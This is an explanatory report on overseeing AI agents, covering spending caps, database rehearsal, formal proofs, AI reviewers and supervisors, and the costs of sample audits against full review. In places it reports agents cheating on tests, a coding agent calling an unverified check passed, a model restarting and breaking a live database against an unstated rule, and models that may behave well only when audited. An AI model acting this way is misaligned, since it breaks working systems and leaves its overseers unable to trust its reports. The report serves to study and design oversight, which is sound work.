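The right daily cap therefore depends on how often people look at the totals. The cap also has to apply to the combined spending of everything that draws on the same money, because five agents with separate caps of $5,000 can spend $25,000 a day between them.

Sometimes the correct amount depends on a running total. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online shop that limits how much compensation a customer can receive in a year. In one run, an agent handling a customer's late deliveries issued refunds of €134.10, €26.55, €26.97 and €2.66 in a row. None of these amounts looks odd, and a check that covers only one refund at a time can't detect whether the last one takes the customer over the yearly limit.

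Permissions limit the kinds of action an agent can take, as a narrower token would have done at PocketOS. But someone has to work out what access each task needs, and an agent with too little access will keep stopping. Permissions also don't prevent bad actions of a permitted kind. An agent that is allowed to issue refunds can issue wrong ones, so it still needs the caps.

Being able to undo an action limits how long a mistake lasts. Whatever the undo relies on has to be out of the agent's reach, as Railway's separate backups were. Some actions can't really be undone. Canale and Soulis treat refunds, cancellations, emails and stock adjustments as irreversible, and correcting a wrong report doesn't help anyone who has already acted on it. A company can sometimes delay an action, for instance by holding payments for an hour, but this helps only if a person or a program checks the payments during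 that hour.

### Test copies of live systems

A company can also have the agent try a change on a copy of the live system first. The most detailed recent results on this come from PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), which tests AI models on changes to live databases that are handling traffic. PostgresAI sells database tools, and it designed both the test and the remedy that did well on it.

Acting alone, the models caused measurable harm 13 times. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but in all five attempts at one task, it violated an unstated rule against restarting the database. Three of those attempts broke the live database. The other two stopped during a rehearsal because the change crossed a threshold the model had set itself.

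The remedy splits the job into three parts. One model proposes a change. An ordinary program rehearses the change on a copy and is the only part that can alter the live database. A second model reviews the evidence from the rehearsal and approves the change, rejects it or sends it back. When PostgresAI replayed the models' changes through this system, the rehearsal and the second model together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others.

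This result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the system would do elsewhere. The replay used cases that PostgresAI already knew. There were also only 13 cases to block, and blocking 12 of them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. PostgresAI had not classified some of the other 378 changes, so the 377 approvals were not necessarily all correct.

The more useful results may be the ways database copies misled the models. Deleting a table takes milliseconds on a copy with 128 rows, but deleting a table of about five terabytes can stall the standby database meant to take over in an emergency. Grok 4.7 removed indexes, which speed up searches, because they looked unused on the main database, but a second database that served readers depended on them. As a reviewer, GLM-5.3 approved a dangerous change because it had run quickly on a small table.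 Claude Haiku 5.5 made the opposite mistake, taking noise in the copy's measurements for danger and blocking almost everything.

A copy is therefore good evidence about the live system only where the two are alike. For example, it needs large tables to show whether changes to large tables will be slow.

### Tests, proofs and what they leave unchecked

A proof can show that a program has a property for every input, while a test covers only the inputs its author chose. In formal verification, someone states the property in a mathematical language, and a small trusted program called a kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the definitions.

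Writing such proofs used to take experts years, which ruled it out for most software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The starting point was the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the procedure:

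1. Anthropic turned the outcome that each fuzz test expects into a statement about all inputs under 64 MB. The program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that programmers write into the code).
2. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled program satisfies the statement, in some cases after patching a bug.
3. The kernel of Rocq, a proof-checking system, checked the proof.

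The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. That is too much for anyone to read, but the kernel checks the proofs, so no one has to. OpenNET also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

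Claude's proof about these libraries holds only for those test programs, running as a single thread in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. The x86 gap is closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete program on x86. More importantly for someone checking an agent's work, a program can satisfy the proven statement and still do the wrong thing. For example, a refund program can pay 100 times too much without crashing.

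Proofs can cover more ambitious properties. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the code behind the messaging app Signal has several security properties, including authentication. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines define "secure" and describe how the processor behaves.

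That is 0.4% of the total, but an error there can undermine everything above it. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the proofs need no outside review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker do. Keles would have people name the exact properties proved instead of saying "formally verified software". The definitions are hard to review for the same reason that a plan is. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work on one project went into the statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review, because no proof can show that a formal statement means what its author intended. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The proof is in the spec*. Their company sells verification services, but Succinct's experience supports their conclusion.

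Verification therefore moves the open choices into the specification. Someone still has to decide what counts as a lost service or a late delivery, but people can read that decision in one place instead of searching for it in the code. Verification may well be worth the effort for a payment system. It makes less sense for a task an agent will do once, and it can't help when nobody can write down what a good result is.

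Mistakes about meaning are hard to find mechanically. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with implicit rules about how the software should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

### What AI reviewers notice

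AI reviewers can look for unwritten requirements and changed meanings without a formal specification. *AgentMonBench*, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, measures how well they do this. It has three parts with 100 examples each.

For the first part, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from detailed task documents for software projects. The code still followed the deleted requirements. The reviewer read each shortened document and its code, and had to list the consequential choices that the document no longer settled.

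In the second part, the document stayed complete but the researchers made five changes to each project's code. For example, a change might count an answer as correct if it is similar to the right one, when the document requires an exact match. The project's existing tests passed with all five changes in place. Each change also had a new test, hidden from the reviewer, that failed only when that change was present, which confirms that the code behaved differently.

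The third part uses real coding-agent sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. In one example, the agent's clean-up threatened saved data that the user needed. The reviewer saw the session up to the objection and had to name the decision the user most needed to confirm.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the raw material and then with evidence that ordinary software had organised. For code, this software groups each operation with its trigger condition and its result. For a session, it groups each request with the agent's actions and responses. It then links related groups, and every item points back to its source. The table shows how well the models identified and explained what they were looking for, scored from 0 to 1.

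| What the reviewer had to find | Best, raw material | Weakest, raw material | Best, organised | Weakest, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted requirements | 0.49 (Kimi K3) | 0.12 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.56 (Kimi K3) | 0.22 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| Changed behaviour | 0.69 (Kimi K3) | 0.13 (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 0.73 (Kimi K3) | 0.16 (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) |
| Choices that users objected to | 0.51 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 0.26 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.52 (GLM-5.3) | 0.28 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |

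Even the best reviewer missed a lot, and the leading models had the most trouble with the choices that users objected to. Organised evidence usually helped, but GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse with it on the user objections, and an older method of organising code often lowered scores compared with the raw material.

These scores could be too low or too high for current practice. All the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, and newer models exist. But the reviewers knew that each project contained exactly five changes and that each session contained one decision worth raising, which a reviewer at work wouldn't know. The third part also covers only choices that users noticed, and the ones they never noticed could be worse.

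Scores were lower on longer sessions. Sun and colleagues divided the sessions into thirds by length and averaged the scores of three of the models. The reviewers pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time in the shortest third and 42% of the time in the longest, where a typical session was about nine times as long. Organised evidence raised the figure for the longest third by 11 percentage points. The longer sessions involved different tasks from the shorter ones, so they may also have been harder for reasons other than length.

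Better search would fix only some of the misses. Sun and colleagues traced the failures that occurred with organised evidence and found that the reviewer had usually seen the relevant material but failed to recognise what it meant. This explained roughly 70% to 80% of the failures in the first two parts and all of those in the third. The people who looked at a dangerous command and approved it had the same problem.

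### False alarms

A reviewer could catch every problem by flagging everything, so Sun and colleagues also tested three models on 50 examples per part that needed a person's attention and 50 that didn't. For models given organised evidence, each cell shows the share of examples needing attention that the model flagged, then the share of the other examples that it flagged.

| Reviewer | Deleted requirements | Changed behaviour | User objections |
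|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% / 22% | 86% / 58% | 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% / 20% | 88% / 22% | 58% / 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% / 16% | 76% / 12% | 54% / 16% |

Luna's 94% is less impressive because it also flagged 84% of the harmless sessions. False alarms were more common with the raw material in eight of the nine comparisons, all except Luna's changed-behaviour result.

Half of these examples contained a problem. In ordinary work far fewer would, and that changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1,000 sessions include ten with a decision that the user would object to. At GLM-5.3's rates for user objections, the reviewer flags about five of the ten:

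correct alarms = 10 × 54% ≈ 5

false alarms = 990 × 16% ≈ 158

About one alarm in 30 would be real. Someone who reads 163 alarms to find five problems may soon stop reading them carefully, and the company will have replaced one kind of approval fatigue with another. A much larger share of alarms would be real if the reviewer handled only high-risk actions, where faults are more common.

Sun and colleagues also tried the method inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on five tasks adapted from documented mistakes. In one, the agent had to confirm that its software could still reach an outside service. All four checks passed, but they had reused a stored answer and made no live request. Codex reported the check as passed when it worked without the review step, but reported the live connection as unverified when the step was added. The review step exposed the problem in all five tasks, though the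 researchers chose the tasks and ran each version only once.

### Whether a live supervisor helps

AgentMonBench measures whether a reviewer notices a problem, while *ReplayRCA*, by Canale and Soulis, measures whether the reviewer's response improves the outcome. In a simulated shop, small AI models did back-office jobs such as working out compensation or applying a product recall. A second AI model, the supervisor, saw each irreversible action before it took effect and could let it through or replace it. The supervisor could step in only once per run, and nobody told it whether the run was going to fail.

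Because the shop is a simulation, the researchers could restore it to the moment before any action. They let the original agent finish the job five times after the supervisor's action and five times after its own:

effect = success rate with the supervisor's action − success rate with the agent's own action

The subtraction matters because agents sometimes recover without help. The test used 62 runs that reliably failed and 25 that reliably succeeded. (A token, in the last column, is a word or part of a word.)

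| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs (percentage points) | Interventions in the 25 good runs | Tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 | 1,008 |

All five supervisors helped, and their interventions in good runs did no measurable harm on average. In most of these cases, the supervisor issued the refund or sent the email instead of the agent, and the agent still finished the job correctly. Even with the best supervisor, about half of the failing runs probably still failed.

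A confident correction can also make things worse. In a related test, models saw a whole failed run and chose one action to replace. On one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund, and the agent then failed all five times, though it had succeeded three times out of five with its original refund. The supervisor's replacement is also an execution detail that no person has approved, so hard limits should apply to the supervisor too.

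GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points when it knew that a run had failed and could see all of it, but by only 30.6 points when it intervened during the run. Its live interventions tended to come early, and 81% of them made the agent look something up instead of correcting the action at hand. The agent could then still make the same mistake. A company choosing a supervisor should test it on live decisions, since a good written analysis of past failures may be a poor guide to how well it prevents new ones.

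DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was among the weakest reviewers in AgentMonBench with reasoning switched off, but it was one of the two best live supervisors here, where it reasoned at length. The shop also has written policies and an exact right answer for each job, which probably makes mistakes easier to recognise than a choice some user might dislike. Long reasoning costs money. A run without interventions had 17 checkpoints on average, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used about 79,000 tokens per run, nine times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol.

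These results come from one simulation, two main types of task and small worker models, and most of the runs were heading for failure. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect reliable failures from a stronger worker, they found none they could use. It is still unclear whether supervisors help as much with strong agents, whose mistakes are rarer and perhaps subtler.

### When the writer and the reviewer think alike

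If an agent makes a mistake because its model misunderstands something, a reviewer built on the same model may misunderstand it too. Suppose the two share a blind spot for a share s of the agent's faults, and one review catches a share d of the rest. After k separate reviews:

share caught = (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − d)^k)

With s at 30% and d at 60%, one review catches 42% of the faults and three catch about 66%. Further reviews can't raise the share above 70%.

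Three findings suggest that s is above zero. All of Churilov's models invented some of the same non-existent packages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models' errors overlap. In Bai and colleagues' study, a reviewing agent approved work that was missing a path check. But these findings don't measure how much a reviewer's similarity to the writer weakens its review, because a reviewer has a different job and often different information.

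ReplayRCA provides some evidence that the loss is far from total. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the best supervisors, was also the worker in 41 of the 62 failing runs. As a supervisor, it raised the success rate across all 62 by 43.5 percentage points. Even if it rescued all 21 other runs, it must have raised the success rate on its own failures by at least 14 points, and the real figure is probably much higher. The worker had failed each task at least twice in three attempts, so these were not random slips. A model can evidently catch some of its own repeated mistakes when it looks at one action at a time and thinks for longer.

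Using a different model should still help. When 13 models each tried to repair the 62 failures afterwards, the most successful model's corrections led to success 56% of the time. Choosing the best of the 13 corrections for each failure would have raised this to 72%, but that figure overstates what a company could achieve by adding reviewers, because the choice needs hindsight and part of the gain is luck. Five failures remained after every model had tried, though some of those may have needed more than one correction, which the test didn't allow. Corrections worked better when they were made at the step most other models chose, but agreement between these models is weaker support than agreement between the same number of independent opinions.

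Giving a reviewer independent evidence may matter more than using a different model as the reviewer. In PostgresAI's test, measurements from the copied database cleared up false alarms for most of the reviewing models, but the same kind of evidence misled GLM-5.3. In the Codex example, the record of where the answer came from exposed the problem. A different model that read only "four checks passed" would have had no reason to doubt it. For a purchase, the evidence could be the supplier's delivery notice, which even a reviewer running on the same model could compare with the order.

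## Choosing between full review and a sample audit

A company can usually afford to run automatic checks on everything an agent does, but not to have people review it all. Once it has set its hard limits and tests, it must decide how much of the remaining work people should read, and that depends first on cost.

### When reading every item pays

Suppose an agent produces N items. Let p be the fault rate, d the detection rate, C the average cost of a missed fault and r the cost of reading one item. If nobody reads anything, the faults cost:

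N × p × C

If people read everything, they pay for the reading and still miss some faults:

N × r + N × p × (1 − d) × C

Full review is cheaper when the second total is below the first, which simplifies to:

p × d × C > r

Reading every item is worthwhile when the fault rate × the detection rate × the loss from a missed fault exceeds the burden of reading one item. That burden includes the reviewer's wages and any harm caused by the delay.

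Take a reading cost of $50, a detection rate of 60% and a missed fault that costs $2,000. The break-even fault rate is:

50 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000) ≈ 4.2%

If 6% of items are faulty, reading one prevents $72 of harm on average, which justifies the $50 cost. If 2% are faulty, it prevents only $24. The break-even fault rate also depends heavily on how many faults reviewers catch. It rises to about 18% if reviewers are as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

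A company can apply the rule separately to different groups of items. Suppose 1% of purchase orders are faulty and a fault usually costs the company the order's whole value. With the same reading cost and detection rate, the company saves money by reading every order above about $8,300 and none below that.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

When the fault rate is known and steady, reading each item saves or loses the same amount of money on average, so the cheapest policy is to read every item or none. Reading half of them gives half the saving or half the loss of reading them all.

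The American statistician W. Edwards Deming set out this all-or-none rule in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), for factories that buy parts. He compared the cost of inspecting a part, k1, with the cost of repairing a product that fails because of a faulty part, k2. If even the worst delivery has a fault rate below k1/k2, the factory should inspect nothing. If even the best delivery has a fault rate above it, the factory should inspect everything. He made four assumptions:

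- The factory considers one kind of part at a time.
- It tests every finished product before the product leaves the plant.
- A faulty part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does.
- The supplier provides replacements for faulty parts.

The basic rule also takes it for granted that inspectors find every fault, which is why the version above adds a detection rate.

Deming describes a television maker that tested every incoming circuit at 30 cents each. Replacing a faulty circuit later cost $30, so testing would break even if 1% of circuits were faulty, but only one or two in 10,000 were. Testing them all wasted almost 30 cents a circuit, which added up to nearly a tenth of the cost of making a television with 60 circuits. In a bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so the break-even rate was one in 2,000. The error rate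 was at least one in 1,000, so Deming recommended checking every transaction.

Deming adds that a checker in such work may find only half of the errors. If so, the bank's break-even point moves to one in 1,000, and full checking might only just pay for itself. He recommends having two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare the results. Two agents could do the same, preferably running on different models.

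The assumptions about the final test fit agents badly. In Deming's factory, the final test catches a faulty part before the product is sold, so the damage is the cost of a repair. An agent's silent failure passes the final test, so the damage includes all the harm done until someone notices. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but points out that the cost of accepting a faulty part is hard to estimate, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. Trying a low and a high estimate helps, because if both lead to the same choice, a better estimate isn't needed.

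### When the fault rate is unknown or may change

Deming was clear that factories should not adopt "no inspection" without information. They need records showing that their deliveries stay on one side of the break-even point, and should keep checking some deliveries even then. Papadakis, who tested Deming's rule against several manufacturing cases, stresses that it assumes continuous monitoring and no batches made while the process was out of control. In some of those cases, the process never became good enough to stop full inspection.

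Agents often fail this condition because a new model version, a new supplier or an edit to the instructions can suddenly change the fault rate. Sampling is useful here because it shows whether a batch's fault rate is above or below the break-even point.

Suppose an agent's orders come in batches of 10,000, with the same costs as before. Nine batches in ten have a fault rate of 1%, and one in ten has a rate of 20%, but nobody can tell them apart in advance. (These numbers are invented.) The average fault rate is 2.9%, which is below 4.2%, so the company would do better to read nothing than to read everything. But it can do better still by reading 200 orders first:

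| Policy | Cost of a good batch | Cost of a bad batch | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | $200,000 | $4,000,000 | $580,000 |
| Read everything | $580,000 | $2,100,000 | $732,000 |
| Read 200, then the rest if more than five are found faulty | about $208,000 | $2,100,000 | about $397,000 |

The limit of five comes from the cost rule. The share of items in which reviewers find a fault already equals p × d, so the company doesn't need to know the detection rate separately. Reviewing the rest is worth the cost when that share exceeds r ÷ C, which is 2.5% here, or five in 200. This works only if reviewers stay as alert for the other 9,800 orders as they were for the first 200, which is doubtful.

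The company must also be able to hold the batch while people read the sample. If the orders go out right away, the audit can only protect later batches.

Deming recommends a simpler set of rules by Joyce Orsini for deliveries of unpredictable quality. If a missed fault costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the factory inspects everything. If it costs less than ten times as much, the factory inspects nothing. In between, the factory inspects 200 parts, and inspects the rest if it finds a fault. This last rule would be too strict here, because reviewers would find at least one fault in about 70% of the good batches and then read thousands of orders for no gain.

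Any rule of this kind makes the workload unpredictable. A company that may have to read 9,800 orders at short notice needs people who are free to do it. Without them, its staff will probably find a reason to release the orders unread. Deming similarly warns that a production manager who urgently needs parts may take them without inspection.

### A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 million

Now suppose each item has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss, and reading still costs $50 with a detection rate of 60%:

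0.00001 × 0.6 × $10,000,000 = $60

Full review has a net benefit of $10 an item, even though a reviewer could work for years without seeing a fault. But this thin margin disappears if the detection rate falls to 50% or if the true chance of a fault is 1 in 120,000.

Nobody can estimate such a small chance that precisely. To show by sampling that it is no higher than 1 in 100,000, reviewers with this detection rate would have to check about 500,000 items and find no problems, which would cost $25 million. Baudin gives a similar example from manufacturing, in which a supplier has delivered three faulty parts in a million. Before inspection, a new delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of being fault-free. Inspecting 510 of them raises the chance that the other 490 are fault-free to only 99.8%.

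The calculation also treats one loss of $10 million as no worse than 100,000 losses of $100. If the large loss would bankrupt a company, the company should pay more than $60 an item to avoid it.

It is usually better to reduce the possible loss. If a hard limit caps the damage at $100,000, reading an item prevents only 60 cents of harm on average, and full review no longer makes sense for this fault. Where no limit is possible, as with publishing confidential files, full review may be worth its cost if the reviewers can stay alert for a fault they almost never see.

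### Using a sample to retrain the agent

Besides helping to decide what to do with a batch, a sample can improve later work if a developer uses the reviewers' judgements to retrain the model. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) explains when this retraining could be enough.

Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The argument then goes as follows:

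1. Developers can train the system on decisions that actually come up, so they don't have to predict every difficult case.
2. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while.
3. Developers judge the new decisions and retrain on them, and the system adapts.
4. Each bad decision costs little, so the whole period of adaptation costs little.

The more formal version uses three quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can matter. The second, k, is the delay before training catches up, measured in decisions. The third, T, is the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that is fully aligned, to be at most of the order of:

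ρ × k × √T

If T grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. The limit is useful only when ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Hard limits, such as the refund shop's caps of $200 a refund and $5,000 a day, let a developer calculate the largest possible loss. If the developer retrained the agent weekly, ρ would be $200 and k would be 175 full refunds, so wrong refunds could cost at most $35,000 before the retraining. Without the caps, nobody could quantify ρ.

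A random sample suits this kind of training because the signal has to be right on average, and a signal drawn only from the most obvious mistakes would not be. The reviewers also have to judge well. The argument assumes a good way of scoring decisions, and Christiano wanted to isolate the problem of finding one. If reviewers approve faults they can't recognise, retraining will teach the agent that those faults are acceptable.

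The mathematics is also incomplete. The √T limit holds for a class of simple (convex) training problems, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect something similar from neural networks. Some of the models in Gray Swan's tests cheated in more than half of their runs, so a later commenter's claim on the essay that the low-stakes problem is mostly solved seems premature. Most companies can't retrain the model they use, but they can revise its instructions, tools and limits after each audit. This works in a similar way but without even an informal guarantee.

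### Irreversible, fast and accumulating harms

Low-stakes alignment requires that nothing irreversibly bad happens before the system can learn. An agent that can delete a live database with one command, as at PocketOS, breaks that condition, so people or a hard limit must stop such actions before they run.

The argument for sampling can fail when a system acts quickly, even if every decision is small. Knight Capital lost only about $115 per trade on average (a small ρ, in Christiano's terms), but its router made millions of trades before staff could stop it (an enormous k). A speed limit reduces k, so it can make sampling adequate for a task that would otherwise be too dangerous.

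Accumulating harm is harder to handle, as Christiano acknowledges. Even if every big change took thousands of days, things could get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Sampling and retraining can correct small harms that reviewers recognise. But if reviewers compared the purchasing agent's slowly rising prices only with its previous orders, retraining would reinforce the increases.

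Full review would not solve this either. If reviewers compare items with the wrong thing, reading more items leads to more wrong approvals. Reviewers have to judge some of the work as a whole, such as a month's spending or a year's changes to a program.

### Patrols and complaints

Some faults come to light without an audit because someone they hurt complains. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies. In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems in the agencies' work. With a fire alarm, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and responds when they do. Patrols take a lot of time, so relying on alarms can be sensible rather than neglectful.

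In a sample audit, the company looks for harms itself, while a complaints address relies on the people affected to report them. Complaints cost the company little and can come from any item, but one arrives only if the person affected notices the harm, connects it with the company, knows where to complain and thinks it worth the trouble. The table applies these conditions to faults by the refund and purchasing agents.

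| Fault | Will anyone complain? |
|---|---|
| A customer receives $20 instead of $200 | Probably, and soon |
| A customer receives $200 instead of $20 | Rarely |
| A supplier is paid late | Almost certainly |
| A supplier is overpaid by 3% | Very unlikely |
| 50,000 customers each lose $2 | A few, although the total is $100,000 |
| A program has a hidden security flaw | Usually only after an attack |

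A drop in complaints can be misleading. An agent under pressure to reduce complaints could learn to overpay everybody, and the complaints would stop. Reviewers should concentrate their sample on faults that leave everyone satisfied or unaware, and rely more on suppliers to report late payments.

Someone also has to respond to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) note that McCubbins and Schwartz expected dissatisfied groups to sound it, but that researchers know much less about when individual legislators decide to intervene. Companies can also fail to respond, as they did when warnings at Knight and Citigroup went unheeded. If the agent handles the complaints inbox, it can settle or misfile complaints that reveal its own mistakes, so at least some complaints should go directly to a person.

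Even a successful complaint usually comes after the harm. That may be fine when a shop can correct a refund the next day, but complaining about a cancelled maintenance contract doesn't help a patient after a lift has failed.

### Whether the chance of an audit changes an agent's behaviour

Tax authorities audit few people, but the possibility discourages others from cheating. In a simple model, a person who weighs costs and benefits will avoid a fault when:

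chance of an audit × detection rate × penalty > gain from the fault

The hotel group's audit read about 4% of the ordinary orders and caught 80% of the faulty ones it read, so a faulty order had about a 3.2% chance of being caught. To deter someone who weighs the gain against the expected penalty, the penalty would have to be about 31 times the gain.

It is unclear how a penalty would affect an agent. It doesn't lose a job or pay a fine, and it may not remember an earlier audit. Many faults are also unintentional, so the threat of discovery won't prevent them. For example, an agent may confuse boxes with cases without realizing it.

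Audits could still influence agents. If developers penalise the faults they find during training, the model may become less likely to produce them, even if it has no fear of punishment. Agents also respond to what people tell them counts as success. Many of Vaid's agents cheated when told that passing the visible tests was enough, and telling them that people would also inspect the method might reduce this.

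However, in the same experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A model may also learn to behave well only when it expects someone to look. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Such a model might hide its abilities or bad tendencies. Training on a small audit could similarly reward concealment, because it penalises only the faults that reviewers detect.

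No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents commit fewer faults when audits are more likely. Companies should therefore not count deterrence as a benefit when they decide how much to audit. They can still draw the sample at random after the work is finished, which prevents an agent from behaving well only on audited items.

### What the EU AI Act and the Singapore Consensus ask for

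Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. As Bengio and colleagues quote it, the people in charge must be able to stop the system and to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

Article 14 sets no general share of outputs that a person must read. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, criticises it for not specifying the level at which oversight must operate. A user might approve 47 operations one at a time, and the record would not show what they led to. The criticism is fair, but a more specific rule might have forced companies to use item-by-item approval, which people do badly.

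These obligations do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August. Under the amended *Article 113*, those requirements will apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products.

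The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall into it, while one that orders soap for hotels probably would not.

The Singapore Consensus is not law, and its main report describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. Its companion report on agents is more specific than Article 14 about when people should step in. It acknowledges that people can't approve every action in a long task, and recommends human decisions at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The methods it lists include approval before an action, live monitoring, review of whole batches and AI-assisted oversight. It also says people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using controls the agent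 can't tamper with.

This fits the cost rule well, since risk and irreversibility both make a missed fault more harmful. The companion report also proposes letting companies relax approval once an agent has proved reliable. That is reasonable for faults an audit can find in a sample of realistic size, but not for very rare disasters.

### Matching the check to the failure

The table gives a starting point for each of the five kinds of failure. A company's own costs could change the choice between sampling and full review, especially for substituted meanings.

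| Kind of failure | Main check | Reason | When to add another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard left out | Automatic check that refuses to continue without the safeguard | The finished work can look the same with or without it | Sample the logs for safeguards that nobody thought to specify |
| Different meaning substituted | Sample audit by someone who knows the field | Software often misses wrong meanings, and one discovery can lead to many similar faults | Use full review if a single fault is very costly or irreversible |
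| Authority exceeded | Automatic check of permissions, enforced outside the agent | Software can compare an action with a list, and the harm can take seconds | Have a person review every request for more access |
| Limit missing | Automatic check in the form of a hard limit | One rare, huge action is unlikely to appear in a sample | Use full review for large actions that no limit can safely cover |
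| Many harmless items that add up to harm | Automatic check of running totals | Each item can pass a full review while the total does damage | Sample items against outside records and add up the small errors |
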